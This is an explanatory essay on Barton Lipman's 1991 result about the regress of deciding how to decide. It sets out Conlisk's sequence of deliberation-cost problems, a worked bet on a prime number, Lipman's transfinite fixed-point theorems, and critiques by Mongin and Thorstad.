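# Lipman on the infinite regress of deciding how to decide

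## Why does counting the cost of thinking lead to an infinite regress?

In decision theory and economics, the regress of deciding how to decide is an unending sequence of problems that begins when someone makes the cost of solving a problem part of the problem. Thinking uses up time, money and effort, so a sensible agent weighs what more thought might gain against the deliberation cost, which is whatever the agent gives up by thinking. But weighing is also thinking and has its own cost. An agent that wants to account for that cost has to weigh it too, and so on.

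The economist Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argued that the regress need not undermine models of limited rationality, because the set of options stops growing if the modeller continues the sequence far enough. The fear that it would undermine them is easier to understand starting from the standard theory of choice, in which thinking takes no time or effort.

### Choice when thinking costs nothing

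Under that theory, an agent maximises expected utility. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of an action, multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, sums the results, and picks the action with the highest total. If utility is just money, a one-in-two chance of $200 has an expected utility of 100. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, a 2013 paper, credits this approach to the statistician Leonard Savage and notes that the probabilities and the utilities may both be hard to compute.

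Savage ran into the cost of thought while trying to define probability. He wanted to infer a person's probabilities from the person's bets. Suppose a man takes a brown egg and a white egg out of the icebox, and somebody offers him a dollar if he can name a good one. If he names the brown egg, Savage would infer that he thinks it more likely to be good. This works only if the man's choice doesn't depend on the size of the prize, and Savage saw in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first edition 1954) that it might. The man may not bother to think carefully for a penny, but he may for a dollar, and then he may switch eggs.

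Savage's remedy was to pretend that consideration costs the man nothing, which he admitted was "far from the truth in actual complicated situations". He thought it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that the man must decide on like any other. But he had not explored this alternative carefully, he said, and he suspected that any formal attempt at it "leads to fruitless and endless regression". He stated this suspicion in a single sentence in 1954 and gave no argument for it.

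Savage's later statement, in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), starts from a different difficulty. He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with expected utility theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" He was now asking whether a theory that includes this cost can be consistent, rather than predicting a regress as he had before. Lipman put the passage at the head of his paper.

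The π example assumes what philosophers call logical omniscience: an agent knows everything that its knowledge implies. The definition of π fixes every digit. If the digit is a 7, then it is a 7 in every logically possible case, and an agent whose probabilities respect logic must give "it is a 7" a probability of one. Real people are not like this. Lipman observes that a reader may well know the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference without knowing all the theorems, though the theorems follow from these alone. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is wary of treating a remark like "I don't know the 12th digit of pi" as enough to refute logical omniscience, since a degree of belief is a theoretical quantity and may not match ordinary talk about knowing. But he also counts behaviour as evidence, such as a stupid move at chess, or a customer who miscounts the change and then complains to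 the cashier.

Economists use the term bounded rationality for the study of agents who fall short of the ideal. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, surveyed the evidence and described a "mountain" of experiments in which people ignore relevant information, get simple syllogisms wrong, or honour sunk costs. Practice and better incentives shrink these errors but usually don't remove them. The errors are also systematic, which fits the idea that people use rules of thumb. A rule of thumb can be a sensible choice if a better method would take more effort than it is worth.

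An old joke among economists holds that rational people do not leave $20 bills lying on the sidewalk. Conlisk replies that if the bill is in one of hundreds of cracks, and a walker could find the right crack only by reasoning through a complicated set of clues, the walker may sensibly leave it there.

The obvious repair is to count thinking as a cost that the agent weighs against everything else, as economists do with every other cost. Doing this thoroughly leads to a regress, because deciding how much to think also takes thought, and the agent has to count that cost too.

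### A bet on a prime number

Lipman illustrates the problem with an agent that can take action 0, which pays $100, or action 1, whose payoff depends on a particular 500-digit number. Action 1 pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it is composite (that is, if it has factors other than 1 and itself). The agent can see the number and knows what a prime is, so in one sense it has all the information it needs, but it hasn't yet worked out whether the number is prime.

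Lipman gives no probabilities or costs for the story, so the ones below are assumed, only to keep the sums easy. They are not very realistic, since most 500-digit numbers are composite and a modern computer can test one in moments. Utility equals money throughout.

If the agent gives "composite" a probability of 0.4 and must act at once, action 1 has an expected value of 0.4 × $200 = $80, so the agent should take the $100.

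Now let it find out the answer first. With probability 0.4 it learns that the number is composite and collects 200. With probability 0.6 it learns that the number is prime and falls back on the 100. That comes to

0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140,

before any costs. If computing were free, the agent should compute.

Computing the number has a cost, and the agent does not know what it is. Suppose it is equally likely to be 10 or 90. The average cost is 50, so computing is worth 140 − 50 = 90. That is less than 100, so the agent should take the money instead of computing the number.

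But suppose a $5 manual would reveal the cost of the computation. If the cost is $10, the agent computes and expects $130. If it is $90, the agent doesn't compute and takes the $100. The average is $115, or $110 after paying for the manual. So the best choice has changed again, and the agent should now buy the manual before deciding whether to compute or take the $100.

Suppose the price of the manual is also uncertain, with equal chances of being $5 or $45. Buying it without first learning the price is now worth 115 − 25 = $90, so the agent goes back to taking the $100. But suppose the agent can learn the price by calling the shop, which costs $1. If the price is $5, the agent buys the manual and expects $110. If it is $45, the agent takes the $100. That averages $105, or $104 after paying for the call, so the agent should call. The cost of the call could be uncertain too, so the regress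 can continue.

Each time, the agent would have chosen wrongly by treating the latest layer of costs as settled. Lipman lists further options that raise the same problem. The agent might try a calculator, approximate the payoff by a simpler function, buy a book of algorithms, or learn a new programming language. It may be unsure what any of these will cost and whether they will work.

Even a free and certain answer is worth only $140, which is $40 more than acting at once, so all the manuals and telephone calls together can never be worth more than $40 on average. The higher levels still matter, because nothing limits what the agent spends on them. An agent that pays at every level for help with the level below can easily spend more than $40 and finish behind one that took the $100 straight away. The agent could adopt a rule of never spending more than $40 on thought, but calculating that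 figure also took some effort.

### Conlisk's sequence of problems

Conlisk has a compact way of writing this down. Let P be the original problem, posed as if thinking cost nothing. Let F be the operation of folding deliberation cost into a problem. F(P) is then the problem of what to do about P given that solving P is costly. But F(P) also takes effort to solve, and F(P) leaves that effort out. Folding it in gives F(F(P)), or F²(P) for short, and the regress is the sequence

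P, F(P), F²(P), F³(P), ...

In the bet on the prime number, P is the choice between the two actions, F(P) adds the computation, and F²(P) adds the manual.

Conlisk was struck by how rarely anyone mentioned the regress, given how many expositions of choice theory there are. Sidney Winter wrote in 1975 that an optimisation that takes its own costs into account "may involve the logical difficulties of self-reference". Leif Johansen concluded in 1977 that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds." Conlisk found only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail, including Lipman's.

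What does F do to a problem, concretely? Conlisk gives an example. An agent chooses X so as to make a payoff Π(X) large, and the best choice is X\*. The agent has enough information to find X\* in principle, but the payoff function is so complicated that finding it would be ruinously expensive. What the agent does have is a free rule of thumb, X₀, and the ability to improve on it by putting in some amount of effort T. Conlisk calls the link between effort and decision a deliberation technology, and writes it as

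X(T) = G(T, X\*, X₀, u),

where u is a random disturbance. The disturbance is there because an agent that could predict exactly where its thinking would lead would know the answer already. With no effort, the decision is just the rule of thumb. As effort increases, the decision moves towards X\*, with some noise, so that the expected squared distance between the two keeps falling. With infinite effort the agent reaches X\*.

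If a unit of effort costs C, then F(P) is the problem of choosing T to make

E{Π[X(T)]} − CT

as large as possible. This is the expected payoff of the decision the agent will end up making, less the cost of getting there. If C is enormous, the agent does no thinking and uses the rule of thumb. If C is zero, it thinks without limit and finds the perfect answer. Ordinary cases lie in between, and there the agent should go on thinking until one more unit of effort costs as much as it can be expected to bring in. William Baumol and Richard Quandt had described such a decision in 1964, and Conlisk takes from them the phrase "optimal imperfection".

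Suppose the rule of thumb leaves the agent $64 short of the best payoff on average, each hour of thought halves the expected shortfall, and each hour costs $6. Without any thought, the agent's expected loss is $64. After one hour it is $32 plus $6, or $38. It falls to $28 after two hours and $26 after three, then rises to $28 after four. So the agent should think for three hours and then act on whatever it has.

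Arriving at "three hours" requires knowing about the 64 and the halving. A modeller can simply write them down, but the agent has a harder task because the technology G contains X\*, which the agent doesn't know. The agent would need at least a good idea of how far off its rule of thumb is likely to be and how quickly thinking improves on it. Conlisk objects by asking why a decision maker who can't optimise in P would be able to optimise in F(P), which will often be more complicated. If the modeller responds by adding the cost of solving F(P), the regress starts again.

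Conlisk advises stopping at F(P) anyway. P is the question of what the perfect decision would be, and F(P) is the question of how much effort to spend on getting near it. Both are sensible questions about how people behave. F²(P) is the question of how much effort to spend on deciding how much effort to spend, which he finds "overly convoluted", and the later problems are worse. He also points out that when economists have modelled deliberation cost at all, they have stopped at F(P).

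Conlisk looks for a better defence than convenience and finds a partial one. An agent that repeatedly meets similar problems might arrive at the right amount of effort by trial and error, without calculating it. But for that, the problems must stay hard enough for deliberation cost to matter, the best amount of effort must be the same each time, and the agent must actually reach that amount. Conlisk calls these conditions delicate. Where they fail, he says, a modeller may have to defend optimal imperfection as a compromise of expedience. He still thinks it a big improvement on models that leave out deliberation cost, which seems fair. In the bet on the prime number, an agent that stops at F(P) takes the $100 but loses $10 by missing the manual.

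Much of the later work has the same structure. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) mentions models by Halpern and Pass, and by Alaoui and Penta, in which the agent picks an algorithm, or decides whether to keep reasoning, by weighing the expected improvement in its decision against the cost. In these models the agent faces F(P) and makes that top-level choice optimally.

One way to try to avoid the regress is to limit thought instead of assigning it a cost. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* models the agent as a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, that makes the best use of the states it has. But finding the best use of a limited machine may itself be a hard problem, and the machine's limits apparently don't apply to whoever solves it, so the suspicious step has only moved to that problem.

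Lipman describes the resulting dilemma for anyone modelling limited rationality. The modeller can assume directly how agents behave, for instance that they think for three hours and then stop. Critics will call this ad hoc, because nothing explains why agents stop after three hours and not five. Even evolutionary models, which derive behaviour from something other than optimal choice, need assumptions about behaviour to start the evolution. Alternatively, the modeller can derive the behaviour from an optimal choice at some level. Then either the agent has unlimited rationality at that level, which the model was meant to avoid, or the choice at that level is costly too and the regress returns.

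Conlisk was less troubled by the first half of the dilemma. He argued that optimising models can also multiply to fit any set of facts, and that deliberation cost imposes some discipline because departures from full rationality should vary with it. He doubted that a sequence like P, F(P), F²(P) would often converge, and expected that economists would have to use learning or adaptation to escape the regress. Lipman wanted to keep optimal choice, and believed that attempts to find a useful model of limited rationality were unlikely to succeed without a solution to the regress.

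## How does Lipman's model bring the regress to an end?

Lipman moves the regress from the agent to the modeller. The agent in his model has a list of options and a perception, which is Lipman's term for its impression of how good each option is. It takes the option that looks best, without thinking through an endless series of problems. The list is hard to write because every way of resolving uncertainty about an option is a further option that belongs on it. The modeller keeps extending the list, and Lipman asks whether it is ever complete.

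A complete list would be a fixed point. The modeller could take every option on it, collect all the agent's uncertainties about those options, add every way of resolving them, and end up with the same list. Such a list is easy to find for an agent that has no uncertainty or cannot compute anything. Lipman wanted a fixed point for an agent that is uncertain and can compute to resolve some of that uncertainty.

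### States that logic rules out

Economists usually represent uncertainty by a set of states, one of which is true. If every state obeys logic, the agent is logically omniscient. So if an agent hasn't worked out whether the 500-digit number is prime, the modeller has to include one state in which it is prime and another in which it is composite, though logic rules one of them out. The agent then computes by eliminating states.

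Lipman traces this approach to Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probabilities* (1967), a reply to Savage's remarks about the digit of π. The phrase "impossible possible worlds" comes from the logician Hintikka (1975), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*. As Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, sets out the argument, Hintikka started from four claims that cannot all be true:

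- A person knows something if it is true in every world that is possible as far as the person can tell.
- People do not know all the logical consequences of what they know.
- A sentence is logically true if it is true in every possible world.
- Every world that is possible as far as a person can tell is also logically possible.

Hintikka gave up the last claim. He wrote that people who haven't worked out all the consequences of their knowledge must reckon with "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions".

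He wanted the contradictions to be well hidden, though. He pictured checking a sentence by drawing individuals from an urn, with one draw for each nested "every" or "some" in the sentence. The contents of the urn stay the same between draws in an ordinary world, but in an impossible world they change, too subtly for anyone to notice within the number of draws the sentence requires. Jago argues that this doesn't solve the problem of logical omniscience. Lipman's model doesn't depend on the urns, because it takes as given whatever states the agent considers possible, however blatant their contradictions.

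### The first few levels

The modeller starts with a set of actions, which Lipman writes as A or D₀, then adds a set of states S₀ and a function u₀ that gives the perceived utility of each action in each state. In the bet on the prime number, D₀ contains action 0 and action 1, S₀ contains "prime" and "composite", and u₀ gives the payoffs in dollars.

To model thinking, Lipman adds a set L, the language, whose members he calls words. He requires only that L have at least two members. For a computer, L might be the set of strings of 0s and 1s. A computation is a function from states to words. The agent runs it, sees a word, and discards every state in which the computation would have produced a different one. A test for primes gives one word in the state "prime" and another in the state "composite", so the agent learns whether the number is prime by running the test once.

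A decision procedure is a tree. Its root is either an action, which ends the procedure, or a computation. A computation has one branch for each word it might produce, and each branch leads to another action or computation. Lipman calls a record of the computations run so far and their outputs a history. Every history is finite, but some procedures compute forever without reaching an action. He allows these partly because there is no general method for telling whether a program halts, so it would be odd to assume that the agent can always tell.

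D(S) is the set of all procedures that use computations on the states in S. The next list of options is therefore D₁ = D(S₀). It still contains the two actions, since each counts as a procedure with no computation. It also contains "test the number, then take action 1 if it is composite and action 0 if it is prime", along with foolish procedures, such as running the test and then taking the opposite action.

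If the modeller stopped here and let the agent choose the best procedure in D₁, the result would be Conlisk's F(P). But S₀ need not cover everything the agent is unsure of about its new options. For instance, it leaves out the cost of the test. So the modeller adds a second set of states, S₁, for this extra uncertainty. A full state is now a pair, with one part from each set, and Lipman writes the set of pairs as S¹ = S₀ × S₁. A new function u₁ gives the perceived utility of every option in D₁ for each pair.

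Lipman imposes one consistency condition on u₁, which is that it must agree with u₀ about the old options. The modeller is the one adding options, so the agent's view of the original actions shouldn't change as a result. With the two possible costs of the test from the earlier example, the perceived utilities are:

| State in S¹ | Action 0 | Action 1 | Test, then act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
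| Composite, test costs $10 | 100 | 200 | 190 |
| Composite, test costs $90 | 100 | 200 | 110 |
| Prime, test costs $10 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Prime, test costs $90 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The cost of the test makes no difference to the columns for the two actions, as the condition requires.

Enlarging the states also enlarges the set of computations. Reading the manual is a computation on S¹, because what the agent reads depends on the cost of the test, not on whether the number is prime. So D₂ = D(S¹) contains "read the manual, run the test if it is cheap, and otherwise take the $100". The price of the manual goes into a third set of states, S₂. The call to the shop is a computation on S² = S₀ × S₁ × S₂, so it first appears in D₃. The modeller can continue like this through every finite level.

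### A limit on what one computation can reveal

Lipman hasn't yet specified which functions count as computations. The natural answer is all of them, but then there is no fixed point.

With three states and two words, there are 2³ = 8 functions from states to words, and with ten states there are 1,024. In general, there are at least as many functions as subsets of S, since for any subset some function gives one word inside it and another outside it. Georg Cantor proved that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. Each function also gives a procedure that runs it once and then acts, so there are more procedures than states. Lipman asks how S could then capture all the uncertainty the agent might have about the procedures. The modeller could add states, but that would create still more functions.

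Lipman's solution is to limit how much of the state one computation can use. A full state has many components, one from S₀, one from S₁, and so on. A computation uses a component if it can give different outputs for two states that differ only in that component. Lipman allows each computation to use at most ξ components, a number the modeller fixes at the start. The test for primes and the manual each use one component.

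Lipman doesn't think this restricts the agent much, since ξ may be a very large infinite number. Even with ξ = 1, the agent can find out everything about any one component, given a language with enough words. It can't find out about an unlimited number of components in a single computation.

### Why the finite levels are not enough

After building D₀, D₁, D₂ and all the other finite levels, the modeller can combine them. Lipman labels the first level after all the finite ones ω. D_ω is the set of all options that appear at some finite level, and S^ω is the set of full states with a component for every finite level.

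S^ω covers the agent's uncertainty about D_ω, because every option in D_ω appeared at some finite level, and the states at that level already describe what the agent doesn't know about it. But D_ω leaves out some of the agent's options. One of these is a procedure that runs a computation on S₀, then one that needs S₁, then one that needs S₂, and so on without end. In the bet, the agent would test the number, read the manual, call the shop, and carry on upwards. A complete list of options has to include this procedure, even though it is a terrible plan. Each step is a computation on S^ω, so the procedure belongs to D(S^ω). It isn't in D₁₀₀, because its later steps use components that come after level 100, and the same reasoning rules out every other finite level. So it isn't in D_ω, and D_ω is not a fixed point.

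If the language is infinite, the modeller cannot avoid this problem by limiting the number of steps. If one of the sets of states is also infinite, a single computation may have infinitely many possible outputs. A procedure could then require a computation that needs S₁ after one output, a computation that needs S₂ after another, and so on. The agent would never take more than two steps, but the procedure would still belong to no finite level. An infinite ξ causes the same problem more directly, because a single computation can then use a component from every finite level.

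Game theory has a similar hierarchy in which the finite levels are enough. A player has beliefs about the facts, beliefs about the other player's beliefs about the facts, and so on. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, built this hierarchy out of probabilities and showed that a player's beliefs at all the finite levels determine what the player believes about the whole infinite sequence. Lipman explains the difference by the continuity of probability. If an event involves every level, its probability is the limit of the probabilities of events that each involve only finitely many levels.

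We can cut off the endless procedure in the same way, by having the agent follow it for n steps and then take some fixed action. Each shortened version belongs to a finite level. As n grows, these versions approach the endless one, but the agent's opinion of them need not approach its opinion of the endless one. Suppose the steps cost $1, 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, and the fixed action is taking the $100. Every shortened version is worth more than $98, but the endless version is worth −$2, because the agent pays $2 in total and never collects the $100.

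Lipman could have stopped at ω if he had assumed away such jumps and kept ξ finite, but he saw no obvious reason why an agent's perceptions should be continuous in this way. In *The Hierarchical Approach to Modeling Knowledge and Common Knowledge*, Fagin, Geanakoplos and colleagues (1999) later worked out general conditions under which the finite levels of a hierarchy of beliefs are enough. Probabilities satisfy one of these conditions.

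### Continuing past the finite levels

Lipman instead continues the sequence, using D_ω as a new starting point. The next level, ω + 1, is D(S^ω), which contains the endless procedure. The modeller adds states for the uncertainty about the new options, moves to ω + 2, and continues in the same way. After all these levels comes ω + ω, where the modeller again combines everything so far.

These position numbers are called ordinals. Some, like 7 or ω + 1, come directly after another ordinal. Others, called limit ordinals, have no immediate predecessor, like ω and ω + ω. The sequence might close at a limit ordinal, because at every other position the modeller has just added new options and new uncertainty about them.

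Whether the sequence closes at a limit ordinal α depends on the cofinality of α, written cf(α), which is the length of the shortest increasing sequence of smaller ordinals that has α as its limit. The infinite list 1, 2, 3, ... has ω as its limit, but no finite list of whole numbers does, because a finite list has a largest member. So cf(ω) = ω. The cofinality of ω + ω is also ω, since the list ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3, ... has ω + ω as its limit.

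There are limit ordinals that no such list can reach. A set is countable if a list numbered 1, 2, 3, ... can include all its members. ω₁ is the first ordinal with uncountably many ordinals before it, so each ordinal below ω₁ has only countably many predecessors. On the usual axioms of set theory, combining countably many countable sets gives a countable set. A list of ordinals below ω₁ therefore always has a limit below ω₁, so cf(ω₁) = ω₁.

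Lipman's Theorem 1 uses cofinality to say exactly when the sequence closes. If α is a limit ordinal, then D_α = D(S^α) if and only if every procedure in D(S^α) satisfies

cf(α) > ξ and cf(α) > the number of histories the procedure can generate.

Suppose both conditions hold. A computation uses at most ξ components, which are too few for their positions to have α as their limit, so the computation is already available at some level below α. A procedure contains no more computations than histories, so its computations are also too few for their levels to have α as their limit. Some level below α therefore contains the whole procedure, and D_α already contains everything in D(S^α).

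If cf(α) is no greater than ξ, a single computation can use components whose positions go up to α, and no earlier level includes that computation. If some procedure has at least cf(α) histories, Lipman shows how to rewrite it so that the agent runs computations from increasingly high levels, with limit α, on different histories. The endless procedure and the two-step procedure do this for ω. In either case, D(S^α) contains an option that D_α lacks.

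There might still be no suitable α if the number of histories kept growing as the modeller added levels. Theorem 2 rules this out. Each computation has at most as many outputs as there are words in the language, a number that Lipman writes as #L. So a procedure has at most #L histories of length one, at most (#L)² of length two, and so on. Every history is finite, so adding up the lengths covers all of them, and the total is at most

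Σ (#L)ⁿ, summed over all finite n.

This bound depends only on the language and is the same at every level. It holds only if a procedure contains no instructions for histories it can't generate, and Lipman defines procedures that way.

The existence of a fixed point follows as a corollary of Theorems 1 and 2. The numbers ξ and Σ (#L)ⁿ are both fixed, and for any number there is a limit ordinal with larger cofinality, so the modeller can pick a limit ordinal α whose cofinality is larger than both. By Theorem 2, no procedure then has too many histories, and by Theorem 1, D_α = D(S^α). The next level adds no new options and hence no new uncertainty, so every later level is the same. Lipman then has the agent choose whichever option in D_α it perceives to be best. The agent doesn't need to know anything about α, which only marks how far the modeller went.

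### How long the sequence has to be

The theorems also show how far the modeller must go in particular cases. If the language has two words, each computation uses at most one component, and the agent can run at most three computations, then a procedure has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 histories, counting the empty history before any computation. Since cf(ω) = ω is larger than both 15 and 1, the sequence closes at ω. The same holds for any finite language, finite ξ and finite limit on steps. Such a procedure contains finitely many computations, each using finitely many components, so one of those components must be the highest, and the procedure belongs to a finite level.

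Now suppose the language is countably infinite, like the set of all English sentences, ξ is at most ω, and there is no limit on the number of steps. For each length n above zero, (#L)ⁿ is a product of n countable infinities, so it is countable. Adding these countably many numbers gives a countable total, so no procedure has more than countably many histories. Since ξ is also countable and the cofinality of ω₁ is uncountable, the sequence closes at ω₁ by Theorem 1.

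The regress can't end any earlier in this case. The condition in Theorem 1 fails at every limit ordinal below ω₁, because each has cofinality ω and a procedure that never stops has infinitely many histories. At successor ordinals, the modeller has just added new uncertainty, which allows new computations at the next level.

Lipman also considers dropping ξ and letting a computation use any set of components. In general, the sequence then does not close at any ordinal. The union of all the levels still has the fixed-point property, but it may be a proper class, a collection too large to be a set. Hierarchies of knowledge can also grow past any given ordinal. Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Hierarchies of knowledge*, replaced the probabilities in Mertens and Zamir's hierarchy with plain sets of states that a player considers possible. With two players and a coin toss, they could construct, for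 any ordinal, a model in which new facts about who knows what appear at every level below it.

Lipman's theorems assume very little about the agent. He gives it probabilities in the formal construction only to ensure that the limits are well defined, and the proofs do not use these probabilities. He thinks this matters because the model describes an agent's gut feeling about its options before it has done any computing, and it isn't obvious what structure a gut feeling should have.

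Even an agent with the complete list can't resolve all of its uncertainty because, as Lipman points out, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. The test for primes is in D₁, which the modeller built from S₀ alone, and the cost of the test is in S₁. To learn that cost, the agent needs the manual, and the price of the manual is in S₂. At the fixed point, the agent can investigate any procedure by using another one, but it will not have investigated the one it is using.

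## Does the result answer the objection it was meant to answer?

The objection was that economists contradict themselves if they say an agent chooses actions badly because thinking takes time and effort, but then let the same agent choose the best way of thinking. Lipman answers that the contradiction disappears once the modeller has the complete list of options. That list already includes every way the agent could improve its choice, so the agent can only take whatever looks best. In this sense, he writes, assuming an "optimal" choice of procedure is "without loss of generality", meaning that the assumption leaves out no case.

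"Optimal" means less here than usual. Conlisk's agent finds the amount of effort that is actually best, whereas Lipman's agent takes the procedure it perceives to be best, and its perception may be completely wrong. If the agent in the prime number bet falsely believes that the $5 manual is a swindle, it takes the $100 and gives up $10 on average, but it has still chosen optimally by Lipman's standard.

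### The premise that people choose what looks best

The theorems show that the list can be complete, but not what the agent will pick from it. For that, Lipman needs the premise, stated before any of the mathematics, that agents choose what they perceive to be best. He argues that a modeller has no alternative, because nobody can predict behaviour that comes purely from whim, and he asks what else could explain an agent who sees one action as the best and takes another. He credits the idea to Karl Popper, who observed that we explain even the acts of lunatics by supposing that they look best to the lunatic.

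People may choose an option out of habit or weakness of will rather than because it looks best to them. A smoker may think it best to refuse a cigarette and light it anyway. Lipman could reply that the cigarette looked best at the moment of lighting it. But then "looks best" means little more than "gets chosen", and the premise that agents choose what looks best can't be false. Every agent would choose optimally by definition, so the proof wouldn't need a transfinite sequence.

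The theorems still add something, because without them a critic could object to any list of options by naming one that the modeller had left out and the agent might have preferred, such as the manual or the call to the shop. Lipman shows that there is a list for which the critic can't do this. For anyone who accepts the premise, that seems enough to answer the charge of inconsistency, though it doesn't yet give economists a model they can use.

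### What the proof leaves out

Lipman grants that his proof is nonconstructive. It shows that a suitable list, set of states and perceptions exist, but not how to find them. A modeller also can't write down an arbitrary list and claim that optimal choice from it is without loss of generality, because the result covers only complete lists. A modeller who stops at F(P), as Conlisk advised, can't appeal to the theorems.

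Lipman also takes the agent's perceptions as given. A full theory would explain how the facts of the problem look to the agent and then predict the choice, but Lipman covers only the prediction. The first step is hard because the presentation of the facts can change how they look. He imagines a player in a game with 45,000 strategies, listed in rows. If the strategy in the second row is always better than the one in the first, the player will probably notice and avoid the first. But if somebody moves the better strategy to row 20,000, the player may well use the first one, even though the game is mathematically the same.

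A complete list also need not contain a best option. Lipman's list could easily lack one, because it contains procedures of every finite length and he assumes almost nothing about their perceived utility. Suppose the agent thinks that checking its answer n times and then acting is worth 1 − 1/n (0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on), and that checking forever is worth nothing because it never acts. Whatever number of checks the agent picks, one more would be better, so it can't follow the instruction "take the best option".

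A modeller could guarantee that a best option exists by assuming compactness and continuity, which mean roughly that the list contains the limits of its own sequences and that perceived utility doesn't jump at those limits. But Lipman declined to assume continuity. He also notes that if each level has some structure of this kind, whether the fixed point has it too will often depend on the length of the sequence. The agent could instead settle for any option within a cent of the upper limit, which would be harmless in practice but not optimal. So Lipman's conclusion needs the extra condition that a best option exists.

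### Whom does the limit describe?

Conlisk doubted that a sequence like P, F(P), F²(P) would often converge, and mentioned in parentheses that Lipman had discussed a "related sequence". Each problem in Conlisk's sequence replaces the one before it, so the sequence might never settle. Lipman's sequence is quite different because each list contains the whole of the one before it, and his limit on what one computation can use ensures that the list eventually stops growing. Lipman therefore answers the doubt about convergence, but only for his own sequence.

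Conlisk also doubted that a limit, if there was one, would describe any real decision maker. The philosopher David Thorstad takes this doubt further in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022), which sets out the regress as a series of problems facing a person deciding how much to save for retirement. He argues that the effort of solving these problems rises quickly with each level, while the benefit of the extra detail soon shrinks. People don't usually work with problems full of facts about their own thinking, and the idea that they do becomes even less plausible as the sequence continues into the transfinite.

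Lipman can reply that the agent never has to solve the limit problem, or even know about it, since the modeller builds the list. This reply works for the list, because what an agent could do is a fact about its situation. It works less well for the agent's perceptions, because the modeller also has to specify how good every option on the list looks to the agent, including procedures that nobody could write down. The agent may have no opinion about some of these options. Somebody who has never thought of calling the shop, for example, has no opinion on whether the call is worth $1.

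The modeller could give a low value to every option that hasn't occurred to the agent. The agent in the model would then behave like the real one, but the modeller would have made up most of its opinions. Since Lipman restricts perceptions so little, a modeller could fit almost any behaviour this way. Lipman accepts that economists must add assumptions about perceptions before they can get results. He added such assumptions himself in further work on games and on why real contracts are less complete than seems optimal.

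### A firm whose best rule keeps changing

In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin gives an example of a regress that never settles. A firm must respond to the wage rate, and it pays programmers to work out a rule that tells it what to do at each wage. Mongin assumes that rules with more distinct outputs cost more.

Suppose the firm does best by hiring 10 people at a low wage and 4 at a high one. To put numbers on this, assume that 10 workers bring in a profit of $100 at the low wage and $10 at the high wage, that 4 workers bring in $60 and $30, and that a rule costs $1 for each distinct output. The profits after paying for the rule are:

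| Rule | Distinct outputs | Low wage | High wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 10 if the wage is low, 4 if it is high | 2 | $98 | $28 |
| Always hire 10 | 1 | $99 | $9 |
| Always hire 4 | 1 | $59 | $29 |

The firm saves a dollar by switching to "always hire 10" at the low wage and to "always hire 4" at the high wage. It now has a second-level rule that selects one of these constant rules depending on the wage. That rule also has two distinct outputs, so one level up, the firm can save another dollar by replacing it with a constant rule for each wage. The same thing happens at every later level. Mongin concludes that the regress never settles unless the first rule is constant, which here would mean hiring the same number of people at both wages.

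The firm doesn't save any work, because it still has to tell the wages apart to decide which constant rule to use. Each level only moves this work up to the next one, where the firm hasn't yet counted it.

In this example, the firm hires 10 people at the low wage and 4 at the high wage at every level, so the regress doesn't change its action. The action could change if some constant rules cost much more than others, which Mongin's assumption allows. Suppose "always hire 10" costs $51, "always hire 4" still costs $1, and any rule with two outputs costs $52. At the low wage, the firm now gets $49 from "always hire 10" and $59 from "always hire 4", so it hires only 4. But it then uses the same constant rule at both wages, so its second-level rule is constant and the regress can settle. Mongin's conclusion therefore seems to need a further condition, for instance that rules with equally many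 outputs cost the same. Under that condition, the regress changes only which rule the firm uses, not how many people it hires.

Lipman discovered earlier work by Mongin and Bernard Walliser only after finishing his own paper, and remarked that their approach and conclusions were quite different from his. Mongin asks whether the firm's best rule stays the same from level to level, while Lipman asks whether the list of options stops growing. The best option can keep changing while the list grows, as it does in the bet on the prime number. This doesn't matter to Lipman, because his agent chooses only once, from the complete list. Old options also stay on that list, so the firm could hire 10 people without running any rule.

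Mongin's deeper objection is that optimisation can fail a test he calls reflective coherence. An agent applies a principle to its circumstances, then applies it again to both those circumstances and the way it first applied the principle. The principle is reflectively coherent in that case if the conclusion stays the same. Mongin compares this to a moral demand that people not use means that undermine their ends, such as imposing tolerance by killing the intolerant.

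Mongin thinks some infinite regresses are harmless. Game theorists often assume that the players all know the rules, all know that they all know them, and so on without end, and he doesn't object to this. A firm can also pass his test by optimising up to some level and then keeping whatever rule it has, though it may lose money by doing so.

Lipman's agent fails the test while the list is still growing, since adding the manual or the telephone call changes its choice. At the fixed point it passes, as long as a best option exists, because the next level is the same and "take what looks best" gives the same answer again. This is probably Lipman's best reply to Mongin, though Mongin wanted the choice to settle at a finite level, and Lipman's list may not be complete until long after every finite level.

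Mongin also argues against economists who say that real people can't define the costs at higher levels. If so, he says, the economist has to define those costs for them or admit that people optimise only up to some level. Lipman takes on this task, since his modeller specifies perceptions at every level. Mongin calls his case an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and says it works only if the burden of proof falls on those who defend optimisation.

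### Is the best-looking choice a rational one?

Thorstad also raises an objection about how we should judge the agent. He places Lipman among theorists who count an action as rational because a rational procedure produced it. On this reading, an agent should take the best option in the limit problem, and whatever that option leads to is also rational. Thorstad thinks this loses distinctions we need.

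Thorstad gives the example of a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. They seem to sense that they might be wrong, since they take longer and feel less confident than they do with a version where the quick answer is right. It may still be sensible to trust their quick method, because overriding it every time would take too much effort. Thorstad wants to say that the decision to trust the method was rational, but the method was wrong for this puzzle and the answer was irrational. He can't say this if a rational decision to trust a method makes the resulting answer rational too.

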